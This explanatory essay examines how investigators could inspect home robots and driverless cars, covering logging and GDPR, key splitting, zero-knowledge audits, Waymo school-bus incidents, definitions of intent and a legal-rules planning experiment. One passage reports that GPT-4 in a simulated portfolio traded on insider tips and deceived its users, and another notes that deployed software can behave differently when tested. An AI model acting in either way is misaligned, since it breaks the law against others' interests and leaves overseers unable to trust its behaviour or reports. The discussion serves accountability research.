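Mayoral-Vilches also gives a transmission rate of 1.03 megabits a second to the main server. Ten minutes at that rate would total 77 megabytes, about 400 times what he counted, so the rate may describe short bursts. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the same research, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledge that they could not confirm that the robot was using its audio and video channels for surveillance. Alias Robotics also develops the kind of AI security software that both papers recommend, which is another reason to rely on the measurements rather than the abstract.

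Sending even a small amount of data can invade someone's privacy, because a transcript of ten minutes of conversation takes up only about 10 kilobytes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the robot's chat service had a separate connection that could carry transcripts, but they don't report capturing any.

The capture is much better evidence of unequal access. Joint positions and service states are among the first things an accident investigator would ask for. The manufacturer's servers received them every five minutes, while the owner had no evident way to read them or stop the transmission.

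Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that this violates two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 13 requires companies to tell people when collecting personal data from them, and the lack of any notice seems the stronger complaint. Article 6 requires a legal basis for using the data, but consent is only one of the six legal bases it allows. The manufacturer could also dispute that the temperature of a knee joint is personal data, though it might be if an account links the robot to a household, because the readings would then show when someone was using the robot.

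### The duty to keep evidence and the duty to delete it

The GDPR requires a "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data, to collect no more data than the purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. It exempts a family that uses its robot's log only for household purposes, but it applies to a manufacturer that uploads the log for its own purposes.

The owner can't consent on behalf of visitors. The manufacturer could justify keeping a safety record by a legal duty to do so, or by a legitimate interest that outweighs the visitors' interests. Training the next model on the same footage is a different purpose and needs its own justification.

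The two duties can conflict even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose the kettle robot passes 40 centimetres from the neighbour's daughter without harming her, and a week later her parents ask the manufacturer to delete the video. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in many situations, but not for data that the controller must keep by law or needs for legal claims. If the Machinery Regulation's one-year duty applies, the manufacturer has to keep the entry "person within 1 m". But that duty may not extend to the video, and nobody has a claim to bring, so the manufacturer deletes it.

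On 12 May the robot scalds the owner's son. Investigators want to know whether the robot had come this close to small children before. Because the best evidence of a near miss was lawfully deleted, the entry from 3 March shows only that the robot had passed close to a person, not that she was a child or whether the software had recognised her as one.

The manufacturer could have replaced the video with the girl's estimated height and her distance from the robot. The GDPR does not apply to data that can no longer identify anyone, but data recorded in a home is hard to make anonymous. If only one child visited that day, the family could identify her from the date and her height.

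After the accident, the GDPR can help preserve evidence. Under Article 18, people can require a controller to keep data about them that it would otherwise delete, if they need it for a legal claim. The boy's parents could make this request the next day, but it would cover only data about him, not the footage of the girl.

### What could an investigator still establish?

Engineers can protect privacy in several ways, each of which leaves investigators with different evidence.

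| Method | What an investigator could still establish | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full log stored only on the robot | Everything in the log, if the owner hands it over | Patterns across many homes |
| Short buffer, frozen by an incident | The last seconds in full detail | Earlier causes, and accidents that didn't trigger the freeze |
| Blurred video | How the robot moved and roughly where people stood | An exact replay of the model's decision |
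| Percepts only | What the software reported | Whether the report was correct |
| Encrypted log, with the key held by a third party | Everything in the log, once the holder releases the key | Everything, if the holder refuses or loses the key |
| Cryptographic proof without the data | That a particular model produced a particular output | What the camera images showed |

Software can blur only the people it detects. If the robot uses the same detector to blur people and to avoid them, a child it failed to detect would be the only recognisable person in the video. A separate detector would protect her privacy better. It could also help investigators, because a blurred figure with no matching percept would indicate that the main software had missed someone.

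Encryption preserves the most evidence, but someone has to hold the key. Splitting the key avoids having to trust a single holder. Suppose the key is the number 7. The robot picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates three points on the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x

The family receives f(1) = 10, the manufacturer f(2) = 13 and an accident authority f(3) = 16. Any number of lines could pass through one point, so a single point reveals nothing about the key. Any two points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the key. Real systems apply the same principle with very large numbers and arithmetic with remainders. The manufacturer couldn't read the log alone, and the family and the authority could open it together if the manufacturer refused to help.

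Encrypted video is still personal data for anyone who can obtain the key, so the robot would have to overwrite it on schedule. The holders would also need rules about how much to release. An owner might get a list of trips and emergency stops, while the manufacturer might get fault codes and joint readings without images. An insurer could get the few minutes of records around the incident in a claim, and a visitor could get the footage of herself with other people blurred. Investigators would get everything relevant to the accident, and the police would get whatever a warrant covers. The recorder should log each disclosure so the family can find out who has seen the records.

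### Proofs that don't reveal the data

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose using such proofs to audit AI systems. The company rewrites its model as a circuit C, a long series of additions and multiplications, and proves that it knows a secret w for which

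C(x, w) = y

For the kettle robot, x would contain cryptographic fingerprints of the model and of the camera image from 17:42:02. The secret w would be the model's weights and the image, and y would be the command to keep moving at half a metre a second. An auditor could then confirm, without seeing the weights or the image, that the approved model had produced this command from this image.

Scaramuzza and colleagues use a bank's credit-risk model as their example, but proofs for a robot would require far more computation. On a desktop computer, one proof took nearly eight seconds for image-recognition networks with up to 3.5 million parameters. Figure's humanoid runs a larger network a thousand times a second, so even at eight seconds per proof, it would take more than two hours to prove one second of movement. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs are best suited to audits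 on demand, which could include investigating a few suspicious decisions. They also discuss methods that need less computation because they check only a random sample of decisions, but a sample would probably miss the one that caused an accident.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the robot was running the approved model. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap, and say that closing it requires separate evidence from the running system. They cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the cars' software behaved differently during tests.

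A proof also covers only what someone thought to check. Investigators of the Tempe crash could read the timeline, which is how they discovered that the pedestrian's label kept changing. A proof that Uber's software had computed every label as designed would have been correct but would have revealed almost nothing about the cause. A proof can't establish that a manufacturer has deleted a video either, because another copy may exist.

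### Trade secrets

Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to keep logs confidential. A competitor could use a large collection of images and the resulting movements to train an imitation of the model, and an attacker could search the logs for weaknesses. These risks justify restricting who sees the logs, but they don't justify failing to keep them. The NTSB published a detailed timeline of what Uber's software had detected without publishing the software.

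Investigators could experiment with a model without owning a copy. An independent laboratory could hold the model, run it on images the investigators supply, such as the kitchen with the child erased, and return only the resulting movements. The laboratory would have to check that its copy matched the one on the robot. Such a test would be harder to manipulate than one the manufacturer runs itself, as Uber did when it tested its revised software.

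Under European law, claiming trade secrecy doesn't automatically entitle a company to withhold information. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that a company that claims trade secrecy when asked for an explanation must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The same approach would suit a dispute over a robot's log, although the ruling concerned automated decisions about people rather than accidents.

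Owners have a separate right under the EU's Data Act, which since September 2025 has let users of connected products obtain the data those products generate. A manufacturer can refuse on trade-secret grounds only in exceptional cases, when it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely. But the Act's recitals exclude information that proprietary algorithms infer from the raw data, so a family might be entitled to the robot's joint angles but not to its classification "child, 0.83".

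## What can inspection achieve when the robot does not understand the law?

Even if everyone with a claim to a robot's records could read them, the records might contain nothing about the law. Suppose a homeowner tells a robot to bring in the parcel by the front door, but the parcel belongs to the neighbour. The robot detects the parcel, picks it up gently and carries it inside. Its log correctly records the instruction, the image, the percept "parcel, 0.97" and the path. An inspector could learn from the log exactly what the robot did, but not whether it could recognise that taking the parcel might be theft.

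Legal awareness is the capacity to recognise that a legal rule applies, interpret it in the situation, and treat it as a reason for acting. In this example, the robot would have to recognise that another person's name on the label makes ownership relevant. It would then have to interpret the rule, since the neighbour may have asked the homeowner to take the parcel in. Finally, it would have to leave the parcel alone because it belongs to someone else, not because it is too heavy.

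A log can help with recognition if it has an entry for ownership, and with interpretation if it lists the facts behind the robot's conclusion. It is much weaker evidence that the robot acted because of the rule, since a robot that logs "not ours, leaving it" might have left the parcel anyway. To find out, an inspector would have to change the name on the parcel's label and see whether the robot behaves differently.

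A robot can obey the law without understanding it. A robot mower that stays inside a buried wire never trespasses, because an engineer considered the neighbour's lawn and turned the law into a boundary. This works well when the engineer can foresee the situation and the limit rarely has to change. A ban on picking up anything outdoors would stop a robot from taking the neighbour's parcels, but it would also stop the robot from bringing in the homeowner's.

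A robot can also perceive people well and still miss the legal significance of a place. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a parked SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6. Federal investigators are also examining the car's behavior before she came into view, including how Waymo meant it to drive in a school zone at drop-off time and whether it kept to the speed limit.

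### The U-turn in San Bruno

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno, California. Newsday (2025) reports that the officers stopped the car but wrote no ticket, because they could cite only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. They told Waymo about what they called a "glitch", and a spokesperson said the company was looking into the situation.

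A glitch could mean several things. The table gives invented log entries for three possible faults.

| Where the fault lay | What the log might contain | What Waymo would have to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | No sign at the junction | Sign detection |
| Classifying the situation legally | "No U-turn sign, 0.96", then "U-turn permitted" | The map, or the rule linking signs to lanes |
| Choosing | "U-turn prohibited", then a path that makes the turn | The weight of the ban against a long detour |

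Officers watching from the roadside would see the same turn in all three cases, so without the log they could not tell which fault had caused it. Waymo did not identify a fault in its public reply.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained that the police used to need a licensed person to cite for bad driving, because the citation went on that person's licence. Since 1 July 2026, the police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead.

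*Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law) requires the notice to identify the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's licence plate. The manufacturer can contest the notice, which creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit. Once it has the notice, the DMV reviews the incident and decides what the manufacturer must do.

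This procedure would have given the San Bruno officers someone to hold responsible, but the notice contains only what an officer can observe from outside the car. The DMV needs another power to find out why the car turned. Inside Global Tech, a technology law blog, describes "Preliminary Information Notices", which the DMV can use to require manufacturers to submit information about traffic violations. For a U-turn, the DMV could usefully ask which signs the car had detected, whether the software had classified the turn as legal, and which other routes it had rejected. The DMV would also have to send someone to look at the junction, because if the log shows no sign, the car may have missed one or there may have been none to detect.

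### Why driverless cars passed school buses

There is much more evidence about Waymo's failures to stop for school buses, partly because many of the buses carry cameras. American drivers generally have to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus but then drove around the front of it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car passed close to the children getting off on one side, then turned and drove past the extended stop arm on the other. The agency opened an investigation in October. It considered earlier incidents of the same kind highly likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

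Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A software release from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus classified themselves as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to make room.

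On this account, the cars had detected the buses and begun to respond correctly, so their sensors were probably not at fault. The software misjudged another vehicle's intentions when it inferred that the car was blocking someone. That mistake shouldn't have mattered, because even a driver who really is in a school bus's way has to wait until the lights stop flashing. The more serious error was that the software let a rule about keeping out of the way override a rule that protects children. Waymo's repair reversed that priority.

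This was a mistake of either interpretation or choice, depending on how the software represents rules. If it has a rule against passing the bus and another requiring it to make way, it misjudged which one takes priority. If it only adds up penalties for different movements, an engineer set one penalty too low, and the software contains no interpretation that could be wrong. Waymo's statement that the system "reasoned that it should proceed" fits both explanations.

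Inspection worked well up to this point. Waymo's engineers noticed in October that their cars were passing school buses more often, traced the behaviour to the August release, and updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

Other counts suggest that the fault in the recall report was not the only one. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts before the August release. In Austin, Texas, the school district had documented 19 by 24 November. That day Topka (2025), an official at the federal regulator, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. By late January the district had counted 23, and its spokesperson said the violations had continued after the recall.

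One of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo that met a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car, travelling in the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

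In this case, a person misperceived the scene. The car's question was the right one, since the duty to wait depended on the answer. Even the decision to stop required some interpretation, because Texas excuses drivers from stopping if they are on the far side of a road with a physical divider, and this road had none.

The January violation would look much like the ones in the recall report on the bus's cameras, with a car that stops and then drives on. An investigator could tell them apart only from the exchange with the assistant. If the log contained just the conclusion "no active signals", the investigator would probably suspect the car's own cameras. A recorder should therefore store each fact along with who or what supplied it.

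Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo did. Most of them presumably knew the rule. People don't always obey laws they know either, so it would be unfair to expect perfection from machines. But a company can correct a fault in thousands of cars at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

It isn't yet clear that Waymo has corrected this error. In November 2026 the regulator opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).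 Both statements could be true if the November update fixed the error of priority and later changes fixed something else. But Waymo is cited only for violations that somebody notices and pursues, and schools were closed for part of that period.

### A planned path is not legal intent

Legal intent depends on the results a person was trying to bring about or, for some offences, knew would follow. If the kettle robot's display shows a path that passes 40 centimetres from a child, a parent can see the intended action, but the path would look the same whether the robot was saving time, had failed to detect the child, or was trying to scald her.

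Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a way to separate such cases in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They assume an agent that assigns probabilities and values to the outcomes of each available action. Roughly, the agent intended an outcome O by doing action a if O explains why it preferred a. To test this, hold O fixed at whatever a would have produced and check whether some other action a′ is now at least as good:

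EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O held as under a)

Expected utility (EU) is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the test succeeds only when several outcomes are fixed together, the agent intended all of them.

Suppose the kettle robot gains 100 points for getting the kettle to the table, loses 1 point for each second of travel, and loses 50 points for a scald. The short route takes 8 seconds and has a 2% risk of scalding the child. The long route takes 14 seconds and has no risk of scalding. The robot can also stay where it is.

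| What stays fixed | Short route | Long route | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 86 | 0 |
| The kettle reaches the table | 91 | 86 | 100 |
| Travel takes 8 seconds | 91 | 92 | −8 |
| The 2% risk of a scald | 91 | 85 | −1 |

The robot takes the short route because 91 is the highest score in the first row. If the kettle were going to reach the table anyway, the robot would score higher by staying, so it intended to deliver the kettle. If both routes took 8 seconds, it would score higher on the long one, so it also intended to save time. But if the risk of a scald were the same whatever it did, it would still take the short route, so it did not intend the scald.

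If a mistake in training had made a scald worth plus 500 points, the short route would score 102 and the long one 86, so the robot would take the same path. Fixing the travel time would now raise the long route's score only to 92. It would reach 102 only if the tester also fixed the risk of a scald. By this definition the robot would intend the scald, but nobody could learn that from its path.

Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2022) starts from criminal law, which has more categories. A person who aims at a result intends it directly. English courts can also find intent when a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain, even if it was only a side effect. Ashton also defines this "oblique" intent. A 2% risk is far from virtually certain, but a person who knowingly took that risk with a child to save six seconds might well count as reckless. If the robot had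 never detected the child, it would have assigned no probability to scalding her.

To choose between these categories, an investigator needs the outcomes the robot predicted, their probabilities and their values. Some modular planners have explicit costs that could serve as a starting point. A vision-language-action model trained to imitate demonstrations has no explicit list of outcomes, probabilities and values, so the investigator can apply the definitions only if someone can reconstruct one.

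Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a more practical version for such models, because their definition lets researchers infer intentions from behaviour. Researchers guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. In the kitchen, a tester could put a second kettle of hot water on the table before the robot sets off. If the robot stayed where it was, that would be evidence that it had been aiming to get hot water to the table. A model that had only learned to carry kettles might bring the first one anyway. That would be a reason to doubt that it had aims in this sense, but it would not show that the robot was safe near a child.

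Many of the rules a robot is likely to break don't depend on intent. A U-turn where a sign forbids it is a violation whatever the driver intended. Intent matters more for offences such as theft and assault, where a court would probably look first at the person who gave the instruction. If the homeowner knew whose parcel it was, the robot's log could be good evidence of her intent, because it contains her words.

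### A robot arm that checks its plans against rules

Engineers can try to build parts of legal awareness into a robot. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, did this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells. The cube must reach the opposite side, but the direct route crosses the centre cell, which is off limits.

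A coloured sign can lift the ban. When the sign is yellow, the arm must first push the cube into a checkpoint cell. If the cube has not already been through the centre, the sign turns green and the arm may use the centre. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. The researchers compare the checkpoint to scanning a key card.

They wrote a dozen rules in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for duties and permissions in which one rule can defeat another. Two of the rules are:

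cube ⇒ₒ ¬in_cell(4)

sign(green) ⇒ₚ in_cell(4)

The subscript o marks a duty, p marks a permission, ¬ means "not", and cell 4 is the centre. The second rule outranks the first, so the ban applies until the sign turns green. Another rule creates a duty to repair a violation, so if the cube is in the centre illegally, the arm has to push it out.

Before each push, the planner generates candidates. A world model predicts the result of each one, and a probe reads the cube's position from that prediction. The software checks the position against the rules, and the planner discards any push whose predicted result breaks them. The team tested several agents with the same planner, running each for 400 episodes (eight tasks with 50 variations each).

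The agent that discarded illegal pushes complied in 64.7% of episodes, 5.9 times as often as an agent that ignored the rules. But it reached its goal in only 66.2% of episodes, compared with 99.8% for the agent that ignored the rules, largely because a violation turned the sign red and ended the attempt. A third agent treated each violation as a penalty, which it accepted if the push brought the cube more than half a cell closer to the goal. It reached the goal in 95.8% of episodes but kept the cube out of the centre in only about 45%. Engineers who encode a legal ban as a penalty may see a similar result.

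The rule also worked as a reason, at least in the sense that changing it changed the robot's behaviour. In decisions where the compliant agent could have entered the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time when the sign forbade it and 53.5% when the sign allowed it. The agent that ignored the rules entered the forbidden centre in 72.7% of such decisions.

Most of the remaining violations came from errors in perception. When the team replaced the robot's own estimates with the simulator's exact positions, compliance rose to 93%. The combined error of the world model and the probe averaged 3.1 centimetres, about a quarter of a cell, but in the worst 1% of pushes it was at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell. A push could pass the legal check because the robot expected the cube to stop in a permitted cell, but the cube could then stop in the centre. Adding a 4-centimetre margin around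 the cube raised compliance to 88.7%, and the robot also reached its goal more often, but a margin of that size is too small to cover the worst errors.

Misperception also made the robot repair violations that had not happened. The duty to leave the centre applied 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else. Waldner and colleagues point out that no measure of compliance includes these unnecessary repairs. A home robot with the same problem, perhaps carrying a full kettle, might keep swerving to avoid a child who was in another room.

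Even a rule that seems as clear as "The cube must not be in the centre cell" needs interpretation. Engineers have to decide whether it refers to the middle of the cube or to any part of it, and whether it applies throughout each push or only when the cube is at rest. The team scored the compliant agent's 400 episodes under all four interpretations.

| When the rule applies | Middle of the cube | Any part of the cube |
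|---|---|---|
| Throughout the push | 94.8% | 65.5% |
| Only at rest | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The robot behaved the same way in all four cases, yet its compliance ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. A manufacturer could report the higher figure and a regulator the lower, and neither would be wrong. A rule about keeping hot liquid a metre away from children would raise the same problem, because someone would have to decide whether to measure from the kettle or the spout, and to the child's body or her outstretched hand.

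The team also tested a change in the law. Three steps into each episode, they added a rule that sent the cube back to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 episodes, and in 112 of those the robot had permission to be there until then. In 114 of the 152 cases, the cube was back in a legal cell by the next step. A log of these episodes would need to include the rules in force at each moment, or a permitted move would look like a violation.

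### What the legal log could not show by itself

The software logged each legal decision with the rule that applied, the facts behind it and the verdict. *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026), Cognizant AI Lab's summary of its own research, states that this made failures traceable to perception, legal reasoning or enforcement. The paper itself specifies that tracing a failure meant comparing the log with ground truth from the simulator.

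In the log alone, the 68 mistaken repair duties look the same as the 61 genuine ones. Each has the fact "cube in the centre", the correct rule and the correct conclusion. An auditor with only the log could check whether the conclusions followed from the facts and might find an error of reasoning, but she could not find the errors of perception, which caused most of the problems.

A kitchen has no simulator to supply the true positions of the kettle and the child, so investigators would need another source, such as a wall camera, a second sensor, or people who label a sample of the robot's recorded images by hand. School bus cameras in Austin provided such independent evidence by filming the stop arms that the remote assistant missed. Few kitchens have cameras like these, and many families wouldn't want them.

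The experiment leaves out other difficulties too. It took place in simulation, with a cube that could not rotate. Engineers chose the rules and the facts that would trigger them, so the robot never had to work out whether a law was relevant. The legal check took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, but the planner needed about 12.5 seconds for each push. At half a metre a second, the kettle robot would travel more than six metres in that time. The speed of the legal check suggests, though, that a faster planner could include such a check.

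### Do language models already know enough law?

Robots increasingly run on language models trained on many statutes, judgments and legal textbooks. GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam in 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. A robot built on such a model might recognise the problem with the neighbour's parcel even if nobody had written a rule about parcels. This is an advantage over a list of a dozen rules, because nobody can write down every situation in which a law might become relevant.

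But answering a question about the law is different from applying it while acting. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. It often traded on an insider tip, even when its written reasoning acknowledged the problem with such trades. That was an older model without a body, so the result doesn't establish how a current robot would behave, but it does show why an exam on the law is the wrong way to test whether a robot will apply it.

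A robot's movements may also differ from the text its model writes. CausalDriveBench found that driving models that were better at answering questions about changed situations were no better at planning for them, and DeepThinkVLA's gripper often failed to carry out the action described in the model's text. A robot could therefore explain property law correctly and still take the parcel.

A useful test would resemble the experiment with the coloured sign. Testers would give a robot pairs of situations that differ only in a legally relevant fact, such as the name on a parcel or a "staff only" sign on a hospital door, and compare what it does. They would also need pairs that differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as the parcel's colour, to check that the robot isn't simply reacting to any change. If it left the neighbour's parcel in 95 of 100 trials and its owner's in 5, the name would clearly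 affect its behaviour. If it left each parcel in 50, the name would appear to have no effect, and correct legal text from the robot would not be reassuring.

### Can makers and operators answer for the robot?

Perhaps robots don't need to understand the law, because people are responsible for them. In Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained that the law distinguishes subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which don't. Robots are objects, so an injured person can sue only the people and companies responsible for them.

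California's notice procedure follows this approach. The DMV's spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour, and the department can restrict or suspend its permit if it doesn't. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. A ban like this gives the company a strong reason to find the fault without requiring the car to understand anything.

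However, this kind of accountability works only after somebody has noticed a violation. Waymo found its school bus fault unusually quickly, with a large engineering team and complete access to its own fleet. Even so, 56 days passed between the first event it knew of and the end of the update. At two million miles a week, its cars drove about 16 million miles in that time. No police officer or bus camera could see a home robot carry off a neighbour's parcel or read a guest's letters, so its maker might never find out.

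Making people answerable also assumes that the right person has the right knowledge. In January, the assistant in Michigan had to answer one question about a bus in Texas, whether its lights were flashing, and got it wrong. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that Dave Cortese, a California state senator, wants remote operators to understand the state's laws as a human driver would and has proposed limiting how many vehicles each one can monitor. That would help with questions of law, but the assistant misjudged what the lights were doing, and better eyesight or a clearer picture might have prevented the mistake.

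Inspection could still affect a maker's or owner's liability. Sandberg compares robots to animals, whose keepers are strictly liable in common law for harm done by wild animals because nobody can foresee their behaviour. The risks of domestic animals are easier to foresee, and he suggests that the law might likewise treat more transparent, "domesticated" AI differently from "wild" AI. If transparency reduced liability, manufacturers would have a financial reason to build robots that people can inspect. However, they could also get this benefit for a display that looks informative but doesn't accurately show what the robot perceives or intends to do.

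### Should robots obey the law directly?

Holding makers responsible is least useful when the robot's owner wants to break the law. If a man tells his robot to pour boiling water on a neighbour, the manufacturer may have done nothing wrong, and a fine afterwards won't help the neighbour. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people the agents work for order otherwise. They worry about "AI henchmen", loyal agents willing to commit crimes for their users. They think the law could give AI agents duties without rights, which avoids the question of whether a robot is a person.

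For a robot with a body, the case seems strongest for a short list of serious offences. A robot can refuse to pour boiling water on people without having a theory of property. The case weakens as the list grows, because every rule that engineers add can conflict with existing ones. Waymo's cars passed school buses because they followed a sensible rule about not obstructing priority vehicles when another rule should have prevailed. Ordinary law relies on judges to settle conflicts that nobody foresaw.

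Strict obedience to the law can also do harm. A delivery robot that refused to enter private gardens would not help a child lying in a garden pond. Human law has defences for emergencies, and a logic that allows exceptions can include them, but they only work if the engineers thought of them and the robot recognises the emergency. A robot that can recognise emergencies may also be wrong about them, and an owner who wants a parcel could learn to describe any situation as an emergency.

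Requiring that engineers be able to verify a robot's legal compliance also limits what the robot can do. Sandberg, reporting a conversation with the robot law scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng, notes that such a robot would have to do without methods that nobody can verify, such as deep neural networks. That trade was plausible in 2016, but today it would rule out most robots intended for homes. One possible compromise is the design of the simulated arm, which uses a neural network as its world model and formal rules only to check the network's predictions. But the rules were then only as reliable as the network that supplied their facts.

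Waldner and colleagues propose that each rule come with the exact measurement its drafters intended. For hot liquids, this would mean publishing which points on the kettle and the child the distance is measured between, and whether it applies while the robot is moving. An inspector could then tell whether a robot had broken the rule or an engineer had chosen a generous reading of it. Legislators have little practice at writing rules this way, and engineers have been making these choices for them.
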